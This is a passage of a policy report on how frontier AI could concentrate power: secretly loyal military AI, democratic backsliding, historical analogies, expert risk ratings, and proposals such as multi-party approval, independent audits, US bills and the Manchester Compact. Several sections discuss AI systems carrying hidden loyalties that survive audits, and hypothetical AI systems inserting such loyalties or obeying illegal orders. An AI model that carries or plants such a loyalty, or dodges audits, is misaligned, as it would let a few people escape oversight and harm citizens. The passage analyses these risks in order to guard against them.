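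A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening. Automation could also leave most of an army's systems with the same flaws if one developer's AI designed them in a hurry.

Of the routes to political power, democratic backsliding needs the least new technology. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Suppose that one tax return in five contains an error and officials have time to check one in a hundred. They can already target a few well-known critics. With AI that checks every return, they would find errors by a fifth of all taxpayers and could choose whom to prosecute. Each case might be lawful, so this kind of backsliding is hard to prove without comparing how the government treats critics and supporters.

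Forethought also borrows an argument from the study of oil states, whose rulers are often less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. No government gets most of its revenue from AI companies yet, but one that did might likewise have less reason to keep its people prosperous.

### Executives compared with heads of state

An executive starts with the AI and has no army. Every route in the table that suits an executive depends on machines that nobody has built on the necessary scale. A secret loyalty would also have to last. Suppose that a developer makes five generations of models before an army buys one, and that an audit of each generation has an independent chance $d$ of catching the loyalty. It survives with probability

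$$(1-d)^5$$

which is about 3% if $d$ is 50%, but 59% if $d$ is only 10%. The real chance of survival is probably higher than the formula gives for the same $d$, because a trick that fools one audit is likely to fool the next.

A head of state already has soldiers, prosecutors and the legal authority to give them orders, and much of the AI needed for democratic backsliding is commercially available. The historical record also suggests that people inside the state are better placed to seize power than company executives are. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites used or threatened force. Elected leaders have often dismantled checks on their power from within. No company executive has taken over a major modern state by similar means.

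On current evidence, heads of state are the greater danger. But they usually erode democracy in public, through new laws and dismissals that courts, journalists and voters can see and may still reverse. A head of state with secretly loyal AI systems in the army would give much less warning. The danger from heads of state therefore depends more on future capabilities, and could grow quickly if armies replace soldiers with machines before anyone can audit those machines well.

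### The East India Company

The English East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders, came to govern a large part of the Indian subcontinent. Elizabeth I granted it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters let it raise troops and make war. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, after conspiring with the ruler's commander and local bankers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and it used the revenue to pay for more soldiers and conquer more land.

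The company could do this because one state had given it a monopoly and an army, and another state, which was collapsing, gave it revenue. Distance also made it hard for ministers to control the company. A letter took around six months to reach London, so they often learned of a war long after it had begun.

Parliament first regulated the East India Company's rule in India in 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan. An act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commerce in 1833. The Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after much of the company's Bengal army had rebelled and 93 years after the company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and the state received money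 from it, so both the members and the state had a reason to be patient.

This case counts against the view that legal authority always brings a company under control quickly, and it shows that a firm can use a commercial position to become a government. But the company never ruled Britain, where it had to lobby like anyone else. An AI developer also looks weaker than the company was. The company had a larger army than many states, and no AI developer has one. News travels faster now, and Anthropic shut down two models within five hours of a letter from the commerce secretary.

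The East India Company's army of more than 200,000 consisted mostly of Indian soldiers, and their rebellion ended its rule. A firm with an automated army would not face that risk, though it might face others if its systems stopped obeying. The closest modern parallel would be a developer that became indispensable to a small foreign state with its own government's approval, which is very different from a developer taking over the United States.

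### How experts rate the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Over three rounds of the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. For each risk, they spread their probabilities over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

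They rated "power centralization" among the five most severe risks. They gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards. They gave the highest-rated risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.5% without extra safeguards.

Catastrophes in this study included more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. An expert could therefore have been thinking of a global dictatorship or a costly monopoly. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths. The category comes from an earlier catalogue of AI risks, where it covers the unequal sharing of both power and AI's benefits. A single rating also can't distinguish between power held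 by executives and power held by heads of state.

The percentages are averages of personal judgements, and they look high when taken together. Even with safeguards, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 0.71$$

Some of the risks overlap, which lowers that figure, and the experts may have been reluctant to give any risk a very low percentage. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. It dates from before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the June shutdown and the accord, any of which might have changed the experts' minds.

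## Proposals to divide access and command

People who want to keep power over frontier AI divided can widen access to the strongest systems, limit what anyone may order those systems to do, or let outsiders inspect and stop developers. Most of these measures take leverage from one group and give some of it to another.

### Selling the models a developer uses itself

Cotra wants the law to require developers to sell any model they use internally, which would shorten a leader's head start in research. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, a follower that needed three months to build a comparable research model ended up 30 months of progress behind. If the leader had to sell its model within a week, the gap would be about five months.

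The follower gets this benefit only if it can afford the model and use it for AI research. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, but with a filter that sent requests for help with frontier research to a weaker model. A developer could also set a price that no rival would pay, or let its staff use an unfinished version while insisting it was not yet a product. The law would have to address all three practices.

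Cotra accepts that a third party would have to verify compliance. An inspector could compare what OpenAI and Anthropic report with the records of the cloud companies that supply their compute. Google owns its hardware, so the inspector would have to rely mostly on information from Google.

Misuse is a more serious problem. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in February 2026 between selling Mythos to anyone who could pay and keeping it from its own staff. If a government forbade the sale, as the United States briefly did in June, the developer would have to stop using the model too. The rule has some appeal, because executives could not privately use a model too dangerous to sell. But staff need to use a model to test it and build safeguards, so the rule would need an exception for testing, and an executive could pass off other work as tests.

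Dario Amodei has suggested a measure that would achieve part of this without a sale. On 30 November, he raised the possibility of making developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's staff started using Mythos 105 days before the public got a version of it. A 90-day wait, starting when staff first used the model, would have cut their head start in AI research to 15 days. They could still have used it for hacking or political advice during the wait.

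### Independent bodies, open weights and several suppliers

Forethought recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. These might include a legislature's auditors, technical experts who work for the courts, and an ally's safety institute. They could use the model to check a minister's claims or look for flaws in government software. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing the model or losing control of it, sharing it with ten of them adds a risk of about 1%.

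The bodies given access would also need staff and compute. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American government's testing centre at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic spends $10 million on compute and infrastructure in a little over two hours. The bodies also have to be independent of one another, so three agencies whose heads the president can dismiss at will would not be enough.

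Publishing a model's weights spreads access much further, but users can then strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the file. A law could require publication after a delay of, say, a year, which would give defenders time to prepare. Ministries would then have a system that no supplier could withdraw. During the delay, though, the developer's leaders would have exclusive use of their newest model, when it gives them the most power.

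Buying from several suppliers directly reduces a government's dependence on any one of them. In the earlier bargaining example, the supplier won concessions worth 27.5, partly because switching would have cost the government 15. If the government already runs both systems, switching costs nothing and the concessions fall to 20. Keeping the second system is worthwhile if it costs less than the 7.5 it saves.

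Forethought also wants armies to use AI systems from several suppliers, partly to guard against systems with secret loyalties. If each of three suppliers independently has a 1% chance of providing a disloyal system, the chance that all three are disloyal is one in a million. But the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 3%, so the arrangement helps only if the other two systems can stop the disloyal one. It also fails if two of the suppliers resell the same developer's model.

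A choice of suppliers can also remove a check on the government, because officials can use competition to find an obedient system as well as a reliable one. The Pentagon escaped Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons because it could buy from companies with looser terms.

| Proposal | Who must act | How outsiders could check | Added risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| External sale of internal models | A legislature | Compare the models on sale with those running inside the company | High for dangerous models |
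| Access for independent bodies | Developers or a legislature | Each body tests its own access, though it may not know of a better model | Low |
| Open weights | Developers or a legislature | Anyone can download the model | High, and irreversible |
| Several government suppliers | Purchasing officials | Auditors read the contracts and rehearse a switch | Low |

### The race leaves less time for safety

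Cotra points out that keeping several companies level with one another tightens the race and leaves less slack for safety work. A developer that is three months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and still lead. Google, which led OpenAI by 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro according to Epoch AI's index, would have lost its lead by doing the same.

Selling the leader's model externally would make the race much closer, since followers could use it for their own research. Open weights would extend this effect to every company and state with enough chips. Government contracts for second and third suppliers would tighten the race less, by keeping weaker developers in business. Giving courts and auditors access would barely affect the race, because they don't build models, and would add little misuse. Of the four proposals, court and auditor access looks the most clearly worth doing.

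A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for it, and a close race does not always prevent a developer from slowing down. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, when no developer was clearly ahead. A mandatory waiting period would give all developers some time even if none were far ahead. It would have to cover foreign developers too, unless they were well behind.

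### Training models to obey the law

Wider access does not limit what a leader may order an AI system to do. Cotra also wants developers to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. This would restore some of the protection against illegal orders that a society loses when machines replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to carry them out.

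Training AI systems to obey the law protects against misuse only where the law forbids it. Forethought imagines a developer that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. If no law forbade building a secret loyalty into the next model, the system would do so when instructed. A head of state who controls the legislature can also change the law first. In Venezuela, a law-abiding system might have helped carry out much of the democratic backsliding, because it would have had to obey statutes and rulings from courts the government had already captured.

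The law is often not yet settled. In June 2025, President Trump took control of part of California's National Guard against the governor's wishes and sent troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. On 12 June a federal judge ruled that he had acted unlawfully, but an appeals court suspended the ruling within hours. A week later the appeals court found that the president had probably acted lawfully. In December the Supreme Court ruled against the government on the same statute in an interim decision about a deployment to Chicago.

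Suppose that AI systems had been running the Guard's operations. If their rule was to obey until a court said otherwise, they would have stopped for a few hours on 12 June and then carried on for months. That favours whoever acts first. If they had to refuse until a court approved, anyone could have paralysed the Guard by filing a lawsuit. A third rule has the system weigh the harm. Let $p$ be the chance that the order is unlawful, $H$ the harm of carrying out an unlawful order and $C$ the harm of refusing a lawful one. The system should refuse if

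$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose the system estimates $p$ at 40%. For an order to guard a federal building, $H$ and $C$ might both be 20, so the threshold is 50% and the system obeys. For an order to arrest the protest's organisers, $H$ might be 180 and $C$ still 20, so the threshold is 10% and the system refuses.

This seems sensible, but somebody has to choose the numbers. If the developer sets them in training, a few employees of a private company decide which of an elected president's orders take effect. If the system accepts the opinion of the government's lawyers, the president's appointees decide. Forethought describes a military system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first, and expects that it would sometimes carry out illegal orders. A legislature could decide in advance which comes first. It could also require a quick ruling from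 a judge before any AI system takes an irreversible step, such as using lethal force against citizens, with a narrow exception for armed attack.

Even with a good rule, every copy of a system would probably respond to an order the same way. Some human soldiers would have obeyed and others would have hesitated, and a society loses that rough sign of doubt when copies of one model replace them.

### Published rules against seizing power

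Developers can also forbid their models to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even by legal means. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should think and behave, takes this approach. The January 2026 version absolutely prohibits helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In lesser cases, Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether it depends on secrecy. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately even if the request comes from Anthropic.

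OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with the document's highest rules above instructions from business customers and users. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. The model must comply with applicable laws but should not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality. These rules cover several tools a would-be autocrat needs, but they are less direct about a seizure of power itself and about what the model should do if OpenAI's own leaders attempted one.

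Anthropic's broader wording covers lawful democratic backsliding, which a rule about legality would miss. It also requires Claude to make political judgements that reasonable people dispute, such as whether an emergency decree is an abuse of power. OpenAI's wording is more predictable but leaves more gaps. The difference may be small in practice, because a careful plotter would not ask openly for help with a coup. They would ask one copy of the model to summarise emergency powers and another to draft a reorganisation of the police, without showing either the whole plan.

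Both companies wrote their own rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline public models, and the company has sold the military a special version on looser terms. Claude is also supposed to refuse openly and not to sabotage its developer or resist retraining. This is a sound precaution against a misaligned model, but an executive whose request is refused could have the model retrained to comply. The rules therefore depend on controls over who can change a model. Forethought recommends that AI systems doing research refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security, and that several independent groups test whether models follow their published rules.

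### Limits on what one person can order

Forethought suggests that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that a developer's security should work even against its own senior executives. A system could enforce this by requiring several people to approve certain commands, such as copying a model's weights or sending armed robots into the capital.

Suppose that such a command needs three approvals out of five. If each person independently approves with probability $p$, it goes through with probability

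$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

An order to a frontier AI system could require approval from at least three of five people who decide independently. If each would approve an illegitimate order 20% of the time and a legitimate one 90% of the time, the group would approve about 6% of illegitimate orders and 99% of legitimate ones. Both results are better than relying on one such person. The calculation no longer holds if a president can appoint all five and dismiss anyone who refuses, so at least some of them need another employer or a fixed term. Independent engineers would also have to confirm that no hidden command bypasses the approvals.

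Armies have good reasons to want a single line of authority, since it is faster and shows who is to blame. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) announced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act in June. The act would require a clear chain of command for lethal strikes that use AI. That would make it easier to hold someone responsible for a strike, but one person could still have final authority. An American president might also challenge a law requiring other people's approval as an intrusion on the powers of the commander-in-chief.

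### Three American proposals

Three proposals before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but they differ considerably in other ways.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
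| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal control over release | No binding safety standards, but a power to block | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Binding standards and a power to block |
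| Internal use | The developer's own framework must cover it (July version); a revision adds audits of self-improvement | The approval requirement concerns release | Tests before internal use; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave the most decisions with the executive branch. Under its July text, the government would license private organisations to assess the largest developers, and those organisations would have to show that they are independent of the industry. But the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes the licences, so a secretary who wanted favourable or hostile assessments could put pressure on the assessors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that the secretary could also suspend a company's AI development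 over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text does divide power in one way, by letting state attorneys general, who don't work for the president, ask to receive some of the reports.

Trahan has since reworked the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July version barred states from imposing several kinds of new obligations, whereas the revision would override only weaker state laws. States could therefore still regulate if the federal regulator were idle or captured. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

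The MONITOR Act would move the decision to release a model from executives to federal officials. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licensing law with published criteria would still improve on private letters and phone calls, because a developer could show a court that officials had ignored the criteria. But a developer would not need approval if it never released its best model.

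The SAFE AI Act draft addresses that gap and is the strongest of the three as a check on company executives. Evaluators would work inside the companies and see models before staff use them. The government's testing centre could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated AI research. These same provisions would make the draft the one that gives the executive branch the most power. Officials who answer to one cabinet secretary would test the models, set the standards and decide whether to block a release, and they would learn about secret capabilities before Congress did. The sponsors promise due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Truly dividing power would take more, such as emergency orders that lapse unless a judge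 confirms them and reports to both parties in Congress.

The draft's timing makes this worse. The secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three proposals mainly addresses people who use AI to gain power. The July FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, much as California's law does. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but that liability would not cover an executive who deliberately used a model to manipulate a ministry. The embedded evaluators might notice such misuse if their job included looking for it.

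Two other proposals would distribute power differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The maximum fine for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, is less than a fifth of Anthropic's daily spending on compute and infrastructure. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would bar companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, which would force Google to split. It would also put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on their boards. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress, renewed every ten years. This would keep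 the decision away from the president but would let a congressional majority threaten a company it dislikes.

Congress will struggle to pass any of this over the president's objections. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If they succeeded, Trump's commerce secretary would be the first official to use the new powers.

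### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: AI does what people want, and people can step in when it goes wrong; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign in November 2027.

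Disclosure and independent checks would help the governments of countries without a frontier developer, which now learn about new models from the companies or the US government. The guardrail on human control would not divide power by itself. It does not specify which humans are in control, so a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy it.

The compact has no published text or means of enforcement yet, and the G20 works by consensus. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which is nearly the opposite of divided command. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His offer to let other countries use the AI Security Institute's expertise may matter sooner, since it doesn't need American agreement. The institute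 would still need developers to give it access.

### A single project

Some people propose ending the race between the leading AI developers by merging them into one project. Its leaders could pause for safety without losing to a domestic rival, and there would be fewer buildings and copies of the weights to guard. One bill in Congress leaves nationalisation open as a way of "preventing or managing" superintelligence, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

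A national project would end the race between domestic companies but not the race with China, which might get worse because a rival is more likely to see a government programme as a weapons programme. It would also remove alternative suppliers, which have limited developers' leverage in almost every case so far. Ministries, courts and opposition parties would all depend on one supplier controlled by the head of state, who already commands soldiers and prosecutors. A single theft of the project's models, or a secret loyalty trained into them, would compromise all of the country's frontier AI.

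In a multinational project, several governments would have to approve important commands, much like the five officials above. The host country would remain a weak point because it could send troops into the data centre. Spreading the computers across member countries would reduce that danger but make large training runs harder. Getting rivals to join would also be difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy but planned to keep its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. A country leading in AI would face the same suspicion.

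Whether to centralise AI development depends mainly on whether an uncontrolled race or a single controller is more likely to end in disaster, and nobody has a good estimate of either. If a race seems very likely to produce systems that nobody can control, one project with strong internal limits could be less dangerous. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to make any such project coup-proof from the start. It argues that even powerful people have reason to agree to those limits while none of them knows who will end up in charge, which is no longer the case once the project has a leader.
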